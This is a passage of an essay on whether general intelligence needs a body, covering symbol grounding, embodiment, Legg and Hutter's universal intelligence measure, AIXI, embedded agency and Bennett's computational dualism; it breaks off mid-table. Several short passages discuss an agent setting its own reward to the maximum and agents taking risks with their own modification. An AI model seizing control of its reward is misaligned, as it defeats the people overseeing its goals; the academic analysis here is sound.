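A dictionary defines words by other words, and only referential grounding connects them to things in the world. Harnad's solution links a word such as "horse" to something like an image, but the image is another representation, and his solution still leaves unexplained what makes it an image of a horse.

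Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything a person senses and every movement they make, from birth. A neural network learns from the recordings of millions of people to predict what comes next. It would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could require, yet it would never have touched anything. Like a language model, it would learn from records of people's interactions with the world, although its records would be much richer.

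Philosophical theories of mental representation try to explain what makes a state refer to something. Most combine information with history. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. But a representation can be wrong in a way that smoke can't, so the theories also appeal to the state's history. For example, natural selection favoured certain cells in the visual part of the brain because they responded to edges. Responding to edges is therefore their function, and a cell that fires when there is no edge has misrepresented the scene.

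Neither condition obviously requires a body. A language model's states can carry information about the world through the people who wrote its training text. Those states can also acquire a function through training, particularly when people rate the model's answers and training reinforces whatever produced the highly rated ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that some language models meet both conditions, and that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

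Experiments support the part about information. In one, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 the names of some colours with the codes that computer screens use for them, such as 255, 0, 0 for red, then asked for the codes of other colours. GPT-3 did well, although it had learned from text alone, so the relations among its colour words must have resembled the relations among the colours. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) discusses the broader proposal that language models' words fall into much the same pattern as people's mental representations of the world, and that this solves the grounding problem.

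Similar patterns are not enough for reference, however. Suppose a program has only the distances between every pair of cities in a country. It can draw a map, but the mirror image fits the distances equally well, so the program cannot tell east from west. Text saying that the sun rises in the east would help, but it would leave open what connects the word "sun" to the sun. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that many networks of words would be equally coherent and that something outside the network has to pick out the right one, so they also rely on causes and history.

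*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether language models might be just as successful without referential grounding. The answer depends on what "about" means in the first premise. If a machine designs bridges that stay up, something inside it has to vary with loads and the strength of steel. In that weak sense, the first premise is hard to deny, but written records can provide all the contact that the second premise requires. In a stronger sense, a state is about hamburgers only if its owner understands the word "hamburger" as Searle understands English. That kind of understanding may require a body, but nobody has shown that a machine needs such understanding to acquire skills and use them well. If the argument for a body switches from one sense of "about" to the other, it is weaker than it looks.

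### The case for bodily contact

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who doubted that Brooks's robots had solved the frame problem, had argued since the 1960s that people don't get about by applying rules to stored facts. A tired person who walks into a room notices the chair because their legs ache and they are used to sitting, not because they have listed the furniture and deduced where to sit. Dreyfus thought people notice what is relevant because they have bodies with needs and skills, and that a program with only facts and rules has no substitute for such a body. He also warned against treating each success in AI as a first step towards human intelligence. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree "was making progress towards landing on the moon".

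The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes that remark with approval. Her paper *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI, and the fourth is that "intelligence is all in the brain". Her evidence comes from neuroscience, psychology and linguistics. The brain structures that control thinking are richly linked to those that control sensing and moving, and people describe abstract things in physical terms, as when they speak of grasping an idea.

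Mitchell applies this to superintelligence. Bostrom imagined a machine that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined one that restores the climate by eliminating people. Mitchell objects that both machines are supposed to be brilliant while lacking common sense. In people, she writes, intelligence seems to be closely bound up with emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense, and it isn't clear that anyone could separate it from them.

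Dreyfus was largely right about programs built from handwritten facts and rules, but language models often notice what is relevant without having a body, so a body is not the only way to gain this ability. Mitchell's evidence shows how human brains are built. Animals moved long before any of them reasoned abstractly, and evolution reuses what it has, so one would expect links between thinking and moving even if thinking could do without them. Her own conclusion is suitably cautious, since she writes "not clear" rather than "impossible".

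Drawing on an August 2025 workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They argue that the only agents that everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and that the behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is evolutionarily continuous with that of people. They suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and that a body may be the key to "actual" general intelligence.

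All intelligent animals have bodies, but that doesn't prove that intelligence requires a body, just as the fact that they all contain water doesn't prove that it requires water. Bakshi thinks general intelligence faces many constraints beyond computation, but still insists on a separate test of whether a feature is necessary, because humans are the only example available and might have the feature by accident. *NeuroAI and Beyond* doesn't provide such a test.

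Its definition of embodiment is also broad. An embodied system may be "physical, biological, or simulated", provided it has sensors, actuators and a lasting identity, and gets feedback from its surroundings. A program with a simulated body in a simulated world could qualify, so the hypothesis could be true even if no machine ever needed a physical body.

### A program that acts only on the internet

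In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan accept the first two premises and reject the third. They define embodiment as presence in physical space. They derive four components of intelligence from five established definitions: motivation, prediction, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. They think prediction does not require grounding, since language models predict text so well. The other three do, because an agent must be able to tell better states from worse ones and find out what its actions change.

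An agent does not need limbs to find out what its actions change. A program can alter a line of code, run the result, read the error message and try again. This is a perception-action loop, and it gives the program the results of its own interventions, which reading alone does not provide.

Their test case is a language model with a memory and software tools that has to earn a certain sum by a deadline using only the internet. It could sell code fixes or data processing, compare the returns and put more effort into whatever pays best. A cooperative person transfers the money and gets past websites that exclude bots, but only follows instructions, so all the ideas have to come from the program.

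The example is a fair case of intelligence without a body of its own, although the program still depends on a person's body, just as a manager who never picks up a tool depends on other people's hands. The chess machine that copied one master's moves against another shows why we should ask who does the work in such an arrangement, but here the person's part is clerical.

Ma and Narayanan also consider the objection, citing Dreyfus, that the world contains more information than symbols can convey. They answer with the sampling theorem, by which a signal with no frequency above some limit can be reconstructed exactly from regular samples taken at more than twice that limit. People hear almost nothing above 20,000 cycles a second, so a little over 40,000 samples a second can capture everything audible. This answers the objection about the amount of information, but Dreyfus was more concerned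 with skills such as playing the violin, which no one learns just from having a more accurate recording.

Their treatment of physical intuition has a similar gap. They first reply that a program can be intelligent without it, because intelligence means mastering one's own environment, and the program's environment is digital. That definition is too weak for general intelligence, since a program could meet it and still be unable to predict where a thrown ball will land. Their second reply is that programs have already learned about gravity and similar matters from images, so the knowledge doesn't have to come from having a body. This reply is better, though they concede that learning this way is extremely inefficient and that a body may be the only practical way to get physical intuition.

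### Two kittens in a carousel

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment often cited as evidence that seeing depends on moving. They raised kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs in a lighted carousel for a few hours a day. One kitten walked round in a harness. The other rode in a small gondola, which a system of bars moved whenever the first kitten moved. Both saw much the same stripes go by, but only the first kitten controlled what it saw by walking.

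The active kittens learned to put out their paws when lowered towards a table, and to avoid the deep side of a glass-covered drop. The passive kittens did neither reliably, but they caught up after a couple of days of running free in the light. Hein later found that kittens with no visual experience could not learn to reach for things by sight until they could use sight to guide their walking.

Both kittens in Held and Hein's experiment had eyes, legs and a brain, but the passive kitten lacked a connection between its own movements and what it saw. The experiment therefore doesn't compare having a body with lacking one. Its result is good evidence that kittens need a perception-action loop to learn to guide their limbs by sight, but Held and Hein did not test whether kittens need one to think.

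The result with kittens also need not hold for machines, because other learners may not need what a kitten's brain needs to learn a skill. GPT-5.1 learned from text and pictures that people had produced, much as the passive kitten saw what another kitten's walking produced, yet it could usually steer a wheeled robot to a toy penguin.

### What blind people know about seeing

Blindness from birth tests whether someone can think about a thing without the sense that detects it. In the 1980s the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a young girl who had been blind since soon after birth. When they told her to look up, she kept her head still and raised her hands, whereas sighted children in blindfolds tilted their faces upwards. For her, looking meant exploring with her hands. But she also understood that other people look in a different way. When asked to let her mother see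 an object, she held it up instead of handing it over.

Adults who are blind from birth know a good deal about what verbs of seeing mean. In a 2019 study, the neuroscientist Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted people to judge how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. The two groups largely agreed, including on differences like the one between a brief glance and a long stare. The blind people can't have learned this by looking, so they must have learned much of it from how others talk.

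This counts against the idea that every concept needs its own sensory channel, and it is consistent with Harnad's zebra example. It is weaker evidence against the idea that a thinker needs some senses, because blind people can hear, touch and move, and the girl used touch to make sense of "look". Like Helen Keller, she had a body, so her case is evidence only about the lack of particular senses.

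Learning about the world without perceiving it does seem to leave something out. A person who has never seen colours can learn, as GPT-3 did, that red is closer to orange than to green, without knowing what red looks like. This lack matters for general intelligence to the extent that it limits what someone can do. It would not prevent them from doing optics, since the wavelengths and equations are available in other forms.

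### Bodies that make themselves

Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, think that much of this debate relies on a shallow idea of embodiment. They see a robot that turns camera images into movements by rules it cannot change as the same sort of thing as a program that turns images into labels. The robot's designers have settled in advance what it can sense and how it can act, so it could never, for example, turn its light sensors into smoke detectors.

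A living body builds and repairs itself and can become sensitive to things it could not detect before. It can also die if it runs out of energy, whereas a phone with a dead battery will work again once somebody charges it, so nothing about a phone is organised around staying charged. Beaulieu and Kriegman want to reserve "embodied" for systems that take part in their own design and upkeep. They add that a program unable to move through space might, under the right conditions, be "more embodied than a walking, talking robot".

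In the 1950s, the cyberneticist Gordon Pask built a device in which metal circuits grew in a solution as he passed a current through it. He supplied energy for growth only to circuits that showed some response to sound. The circuits became sensitive to vibration, although nobody had designed a part to detect it.

Beaulieu and Kriegman give a good reason not to expect anything special from adding a camera and wheels to a computer. They don't show that general intelligence needs the richer kind of body, and mainly promise more flexible machines. Adult humans have general intelligence without growing new sense organs. Physicists built receivers to detect radio waves, and a machine that can design sensors could extend its senses in the same way.

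### Whether a mind has to be modelled

In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith also conclude that general machine intelligence is impossible, but their argument has little to do with bodies. They argue that a generally intelligent machine would have to be able to emulate human dialogue, and that no program can do this because nobody can model human dialogue mathematically. If the argument worked, it would rule out generally intelligent robots too.

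Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, rest the case on the claim that complex systems are not ergodic. A process is ergodic if the average over a long time in one case equals the average over many cases at once. They borrow a non-ergodic example from Ole Peters, who works on the economics of risk. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a player who starts with 100, wins once and loses once has 90.

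| | After 2 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all possible outcomes | about 110 | about 265 |
| Player with equal numbers of wins and losses | 90 | about 35 |

Machine learning adjusts a program to make few errors on past examples. Good results on those examples guarantee good results on later cases only if the later cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith hold that people and their surroundings are complex, non-ergodic systems, so the distribution will always differ and the guarantee never applies.

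Some critics reply that a computer could simulate a brain, citing the physicist David Deutsch's 1985 principle that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that they never called the brain uncomputable. They claim that nobody can obtain the model needed for such a simulation, because it would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles. That is a good answer to proposals to copy a brain particle by particle, but today's AI systems don't work that way.

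Landgrebe and Smith's argument shows that a program has no guarantee of good results when the future differs from the past it learned from, but not that the program will fail. People also learn from a past that differs from the future, and their results aren't guaranteed either. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can still respond well to new situations, and that this ability is what intelligence is. But they need to show that no program could have it, and non-ergodicity alone doesn't show that, since two lines of arithmetic can describe a non-ergodic gamble. They rightly acknowledge that real complex systems are much harder to model, but this leaves open how good an incomplete model can be.

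They also expect that machines will fail on sequences absent from their training material. But the AI model's disproof of Erdős's conjecture can't have been in its training material, because nobody had found it before. The disproof's novelty also weakens their complaints about benchmarks. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 problems from a programming test that a strong model had not reliably solved. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems and signs that models had seen some of the answers. Seeing the answers raises a model's score, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which lowers it.

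A machine doesn't generally need a model of a human mind to exceed human performance. Chess programs beat the world champion without one. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith write that a machine can emulate a mind only in part, as a forecast emulates the weather only in part. But a computer's incomplete forecast is still far better than a person's guess from looking at the sky. Persuading or teaching people does require predicting them, but a machine only has to predict them better than other people do, and people's models of each other are also incomplete. If general intelligence means reproducing everything a human mind does, Landgrebe and Smith may be right that no machine will have it. A machine without it could still be superintelligent by Good's definition or Bostrom's.

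### Necessary, likely or humanlike

"Intelligence requires a body" can mean that no bodiless machine could be generally intelligent. Nobody has a good argument for this. The second premise is sound, since a machine with no outside information could not know anything about today's world, but that information can come through text, recordings and a network connection. The kittens and the blind girl show how particular skills and concepts develop in animals and people that have bodies. The claim could still be true, because people disagree about whether any existing machine is generally intelligent, but the evidence gives little reason to believe it.

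The claim that general intelligence requires a body can also mean that a body is the most likely route to it. Ma and Narayanan accept this version. They expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, because it is so hard to build a digital environment as rich and consistent as the physical world. In the master's thesis *An Eye for an 'I'*, Miller (2025) adds that agents with bodies might learn from far less data. One of the thesis's examples is AlphaGo, which learned from more than 160,000 stored games of Go and then played millions against itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol can have played no more than 50,000 in his life. But AlphaGo still won their match four games to one, and having a body doesn't obviously explain how quickly a person learns a board game. As of late 2026, the forecast that embodied systems will come first looks doubtful, because the most general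 systems so far learned mainly from text and recorded images, and people connected them to robots only afterwards. A body may still be the quickest way to learn manual skills.

A machine may need a body to have concepts like a person's, even if it doesn't need one to be generally intelligent. A blind girl's idea of looking differed from her mother's because her body gave her a different way of exploring things, and the concepts of a machine that has never been hungry or tired may differ from people's much more. The girl and her mother could still talk about looking, and a machine could likewise know a great deal about hunger. The difference might matter if a doctor relied on the machine to judge how badly a treatment would hurt, but it wouldn't stop the machine from finding a better treatment.

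## Perception and action in formal definitions of superintelligence

The leading mathematical theory of an ideally intelligent machine includes sensing and acting, but not a body. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reduced many informal definitions of intelligence to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then expressed each part of that phrase mathematically.

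### Actions, observations and rewards

In this theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent sends back an action. They take turns, producing a history o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂ and so on. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action after any history. The environment, written μ, gives the probability of each observation and reward.

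Legg and Hutter's example is a game with two coins. Each round, the player guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads, sees the coins land, and gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess. With fair coins, always guessing 1 is right half the time, and either other guess is right a quarter of the time. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, guessing 2 is right in 64% of rounds and guessing 1 in only 32%. A good agent notices the bias from its observations and changes its guess.

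In the perception-action loop, the agent π is the function f, and the environment μ combines g and h with a rule for rewards. The agent receives input during the run, as a persistent Turing machine does. The agent can be anything, even a person pressing keys. Legg and Hutter apply the limits of Turing's 1936 theory to the environment instead, requiring that a Turing machine be able to calculate the environment's probabilities. They defend this requirement by arguing that standard physics contains no law known to be uncomputable.

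### A score over all environments

Legg and Hutter measure the complexity of an environment, K, as Cockshott and Michaelson measured information, by the length in bits of the shortest program for it. The program runs on a fixed universal Turing machine, which they call the reference machine. A trillion zeros in a row have a low K, because a short program can print them, whereas a long random string has a high one. The universal intelligence of a policy is

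Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every computable environment μ whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect there. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

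Suppose there were only two environments, with K of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32.

| Agent | Expected reward, 3-bit environment | Expected reward, 5-bit environment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 + 0.00625 = 0.10625 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.05 + 0.03125 = 0.08125 |

B collects more total reward, but A scores higher because it does better in the simpler environment. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects to this bias toward simple environments, since almost all environments have a K above 100, yet those with a K of 100 or less almost completely determine the score. A program that specified the position of every plate in a kitchen would surely need more than 100 bits, so loading that kitchen's dishwasher would add less than 10^−30 to an agent's score. An agent that could load it would presumably also do well in many simpler environments, which would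 contribute most of its score.

K is uncomputable, so nobody can work out a real agent's exact score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) accepts that the measure is only a theoretical definition and tries to estimate it. In late 2026, AI companies discussed a measure that involves no actions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare models by how well they predict text. A model has a perplexity of 8 if its predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that this is an excellent research tool but leaves out the later training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Legg and Hutter raised a similar doubt about text-compression tests in 2007. They pointed out that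 a young child knows a lot about how to interact with the world, but little of that knowledge would help to compress an encyclopedia.

### How AIXI chooses

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, AIXI, in 2000. With m as the last turn, AIXI chooses its action at turn k by the rule

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program q that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, would output the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ on the reference machine, and ℓ(q) is the length of q. In words, AIXI considers every program that could have produced its history so far and gives shorter programs more weight. It works out what each program would output in response to every possible series of future actions, then takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward.

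Suppose that only two programs fit the history, one of 3 bits and one of 5. In the 3-bit program, the left lever always gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. The 5-bit program reverses these rewards. The programs' weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 4 to 1, so the expected reward is 0.8 for the left lever and 0.2 for the right, and AIXI pulls the left lever. If that gives no reward, the 3-bit program no longer fits, and AIXI pulls the right lever from then on.

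The real AIXI would have to evaluate infinitely many programs, including some that never finish, so no computer can run it. Legg and Hutter use it as an ideal to define the top of the scale. Good and Bostrom defined superintelligence in words, by comparison with people, but AIXI's place at the top doesn't depend on human intelligence.

### A player outside the game

The theory covers sensing and acting only as an exchange of symbols. Three of its assumptions fail for any robot.

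First, AIXI computes outside the world, so its calculations use none of the environment's energy, memory or space. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares it to Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and he can hold every possible game in his head. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's view that the mind is separate from the physical world.

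The environment also waits for each action. A ball in flight would stop in the air until the agent had finished thinking, so delay could never make a hand overshoot. Legg and Hutter left out computing time on purpose. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person because its brain is smaller. That is a fair point about what "intelligence" means, but it doesn't help predict what a machine can do by a deadline. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, note that a real agent built this way would "compute forever, never taking any action at all".

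Lastly, nothing in the environment can alter how AIXI chooses its actions, whereas a robot can fall downstairs, run out of power or have its program rewritten. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent that ignores the possibility of such changes may take serious risks. Rewards raise a related problem. Legg and Hutter concede that the universe doesn't provide rewards, and that an agent in control of its own reward could simply set it to the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs.

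### Putting the agent inside

Orseau and Ring remove these assumptions in stages. They begin with a time limit, using Stuart Russell's idea of judging a program by how well it does on a given computer. If the program has no action ready after, say, 0.01 seconds, the computer sends a default one. Next they store the agent's program and memory in the environment, which can change both. Finally, the environment also does the agent's computing. The value of the agent at any point is then

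V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ(πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

Here πₜ is the agent's whole program and memory at time t, and ρ is the probability that the environment turns the earlier versions into this one. The function u gives the value of what has happened, and γₜ is the weight given to time t. The formula has no separate term for actions, because sending a signal to a motor is one of the things that happen in the environment. The designer chooses only the first version, π₁, which can be no longer than a set maximum, and the environment produces every later version.

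The example is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart. Small moving patterns called gliders may come in from outside and destroy it. A 10-by-10 square has 2^100 possible starting patterns, and the best is the one whose heart has the longest expected survival time. A good pattern might have to detect gliders and dodge or block them.

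This definition is much closer to a robot's situation. It also nearly amounts to saying that the best machine is whichever one would turn out best. Orseau and Ring admit that they know too little about ρ, which stands for the universe, to solve the equation. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the definition is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

Demski and Garrabrant focus on how an agent, whom they call Emmy, reasons from inside her world. She is smaller than the world, so she can't store an exact model of it. The truth is therefore not among her hypotheses, and the usual guarantees for learning from evidence fail. She is made of ordinary parts and can alter them, perhaps for the worse. When she reasons about the world, her own choice is one of the facts she has to consider.

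They use a choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill to show the trouble this can cause. A program with access to its own code searches for a proof that taking the five pays more than taking the ten. If it finds one, it takes the five; otherwise, it takes the ten. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

1. If there is a proof of P, the program will find it and take the five.
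2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is true as well, because in standard logic an if-statement counts as true when its condition is false, and the program doesn't take the ten.
3. So a proof of P would make P true, and the program can prove this.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, anyone who can prove that a proof of P would make P true can also prove P.

Given enough time to search, the program therefore finds a proof of P and takes the five. This is a fault in one way of reasoning about one's own actions. It is not evidence that machines in general will choose badly, since a program that only compares 5 with 10 takes the ten. Engineers can build working agents without a complete theory of them, as evolution did, but those agents would lack the guarantees that a theory might give.

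Researchers have also tried to repair AIXI itself. It is uncomputable but considers only computable environments, so it can't exactly represent a world that contains another AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter favour a version called reflective AIXI, which can represent agents like itself because its hypotheses include machines with access to an "oracle". This version still has unlimited computing power. They also studied a simpler version that predicts its own actions along with everything else. If an adversary picks its actions, this agent may never become sure of the very simple rule that the world sends back whatever digit the agent has just sent. A small change to how the agent calculates probabilities lets it learn any deterministic environment. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the unmodified agent would fail if it chose its own actions.

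### Dependence on the reference machine

The score and AIXI both depend on program lengths, which depend on the reference machine. The choice of machine hardly matters for describing data. If universal machine A can run universal machine B's programs with a 500-bit translator, switching from B to A adds at most 500 bits to K for any string. Such results are called invariance theorems. A similar theorem limits how many extra mistakes a predictor can make, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) accordingly says that prediction works with any choice of machine.

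Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no such theorem holds for AIXI. For any computable policy, however poor, they construct a reference machine on which a very short program describes a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after a single departure from it, a state they call "hell". In one version, AIXI initially considers this world ten times as likely as all the ordinary possibilities together, so it can expect a reward of at most 1/11, or about 0.09, from departing. As long as it expects more than 0.1 from the policy, it follows the policy and never learns that departing would not lead to hell.

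Suppose the task is to predict a string of 0s and 1s, with a reward for each correct digit. If the policy gets only every third digit right, so will AIXI, while flipping a coin would get half right on average. Yet the bad machine can run the original machine's programs with a translator of no more than 4 bits, so a short translator in that direction doesn't make a machine safe to use. Leike and Hutter also show that, if the machine used for scoring is chosen suitably, a policy of doing nothing can score as close to the maximum as one likes.

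*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the choice of machine matters only when there is little data, and that the predictor can be given all of science at the start. This works for prediction but doesn't protect AIXI from every bad machine, because someone who knew the data could choose a machine that makes AIXI expect hell (zero reward forever) only if it departs from a given policy after the data ends.

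A better remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to how likely it thinks each one is, and acts on it for a while. But Leike and Hutter describe one exploring agent that has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. One could also ban unnatural machines, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

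Legg and Hutter had conceded in 2007 that a new reference machine could change the ranking of agents, though they expected little effect on highly intelligent ones if the machines were simple. The bad machines show that AIXI is the most intelligent agent only relative to a reference machine. They don't refute Legg and Hutter's expectation, because they are contrived.

### Bennett's computational dualism

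In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) attributes this result to a mistake in how people think about AI. Descartes thought an immaterial mind controls the body through the pineal gland. Bennett thinks AI researchers treat software the same way, as a mind that controls hardware through an interpreter (whatever turns a program into behaviour). If f₁ is the software, f₂ the interpreter and f₃ the world, the outcome is f₃(f₂(f₁)). How software behaves depends on its interpreter, so Bennett considers any claim about the intelligence of f₁ alone subjective.

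As a toy case, take a robot whose charger is two steps to its left. Its program is 100.

| | Interpreter A | Interpreter B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 means | turn left | turn right |
| 0 means | step forward | step forward |
| Result of 100 | reaches the charger | ends up four steps from the charger |

How well the program 100 finds the charger is undefined until somebody specifies the interpreter. In a mirror image of the room, B would succeed instead.

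One reply is that a translator can correct for the difference between interpreters. Three right turns amount to a left turn, so 11100 reaches the charger on interpreter B. If B is universal, one can give it the instruction "read every 1 as 111" once, and then run any of A's programs unchanged. This is the idea behind the invariance theorem, and it means that changing interpreters never permanently removes an ability. But the theorem guarantees only that some program reaches the charger on B, not that 100 does. Leike and Hutter also showed that the theorem doesn't limit how much reward an agent like AIXI can lose when program lengths determine its beliefs.

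Bennett also relies on Leike and Hutter's result for something it doesn't show. Their reference machine sets the weights that AIXI initially gives to different environments, but it doesn't run AIXI. A policy in Legg and Hutter's theory is a rule from histories to actions, which already includes the interpreter's work. The robot that turns left and the robot that turns right therefore have different policies and can score differently, though both run 100. The measure is relative because of how it weights environments, not because it scores uninterpreted software. The toy case does support Bennett's claim about interpreters, but few people would deny the claim once it is put that way.

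It is also a fact that 100 on interpreter A reaches the charger in this room. A particular program on particular hardware has definite abilities, and people who test AI systems test such combinations. The scores of language models on robots, for example, depend on the controls as well as on the model. Bennett is right that crediting such a score to the software alone would be careless. But engineers work hard to make different computers interpret the same program in the same way, so a chess program that beats every human on one laptop will normally do so on another of similar speed. In that sense, we can talk about what the program can do without naming the laptop.

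*Intelligence as Computation* (2024) also finds a "shadow" of dualism in research on intelligence but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that if intelligence is a kind of computation, and both digital and analogue devices can compute, there is no need to separate the brain from the body.

### The weakest correct policy

Bennett's alternative is "pancomputational enactivism". Enactivism is the view that thinking is something an organism does with its body and surroundings, as when someone solves a sum on paper. "Pancomputational" means everything counts as a computational system. Bennett starts from the possible states of the environment and treats a fact as the set of states in which it is true. Any real system can register or produce only some facts, and Bennett calls this limited vocabulary an abstraction layer. A robot's sensors, circuits and motors would set its vocabulary.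 A task consists of inputs, which are incomplete descriptions, and the correct ways of completing them. A policy is a constraint on how to complete them.

Many policies may fit the examples a system has seen. AIXI favours short programs, but Bennett favours "weak" policies, which are compatible with the largest number of possible statements. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, whereas weakness depends on what a policy permits. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) gives a proof that the weakest policy is the best choice if every possible set of correct completions is equally likely. Suppose there are three unseen completions, any of which may turn out to be correct, so there are eight possible sets of correct ones. A policy that permits two of the three can accommodate four of those sets, so it has a 50% chance of still being right. A policy that permits only one can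 accommodate two sets, so its chance is 25%.

Bennett's upper bound on intelligent behaviour comes from choosing the vocabulary that allows the weakest correct policies for a task, then choosing the weakest of those policies. The ideal vocabulary contains every fact about the environment, so no physical system can have it. A very large vocabulary could also make tasks too hard to compute. Bennett concludes that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed.

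The bound assumes that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett argues that any other distribution would imply that the environment prefers some goals. But a distribution can be uneven without reflecting a preference, as the distribution of weather is, and the tasks people set are far from a random sample. The number of statements a policy permits also depends on the vocabulary, so for any system that can be built, choosing a vocabulary raises much the same problem as choosing a reference machine. Bennett avoids this at the upper limit by including every fact in the vocabulary, but no machine can reach that limit.

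Even if Bennett's bound is correct, it doesn't show how close humans are to it. Human eyes, hands and brains have a limited vocabulary too. A machine could be far below the bound and still far above every human, and it could extend its vocabulary with new instruments. The bound gives even less support to the claim that such machines would be "safer", since a machine could be dangerous without approaching the theoretical maximum.

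### Claims that depend on AIXI

These criticisms undermine the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible in any absolute sense, and the hope that Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent one objective score. They also count against applying results about AIXI directly to physical machines. An argument that depends on the agent having unlimited computing power or being safe from damage doesn't carry over to a machine with neither. Some reasoning about the risks of AI uses models of this type, and Bennett is right to ask for a defense of the step from model to machine. But an argument that an agent will try to control its own reward may not depend on either assumption, so each argument has to be checked separately.

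Most claims about superintelligence don't depend on AIXI. Good and Bostrom compare what a machine achieves with what people achieve, and that comparison can cover a whole system, including its computer, sensors and tools. Whether such a system designs better medicines than any chemist doesn't depend on which reference machine a theorist chooses. The prediction that someone will build one could still be wrong, but because of data, hardware or the difficulty of the work.

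## How far observation and experiment would limit a superintelligence

A chemist who has designed a promising drug still has to test it in cells, then in animals, then in patients. A superintelligent chemist would also have to wait for the cells to grow. So even if machines come to think far better than people, the physical world may still limit how fast or how much they achieve.

### Environment, experiments and adoption

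François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network software, argued in a 2017 essay against the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. He held that intelligence belongs to a whole system of brain, body, upbringing and culture. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and he wrote that a smart person raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". He compared improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting more goods to come out. Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted and answered much of the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI.

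Yudkowsky replied that a mind may need some experience without needing so much that it slows everything down. The program AlphaGo Zero, for example, started with only the rules of Go and took three days to teach itself to play better than any human. He also asked why Chollet's argument doesn't rule out people being much more capable than chimpanzees, who have bodies and surroundings too. That is a good answer to the claim that the environment sets a hard limit on every mind, since people and chimpanzees share a planet and have done very different things with it. AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence because it could play millions of games inside a computer, and a chemist can't test a drug that way.

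Chollet's conveyor belt is still a fair warning that a process goes no faster than its slowest part. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024), who runs the AI company Anthropic, tries to identify the slow parts. He borrows his approach from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and he asks what a world with plenty of intelligence would similarly run short of.

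| Limiting factor | Example |
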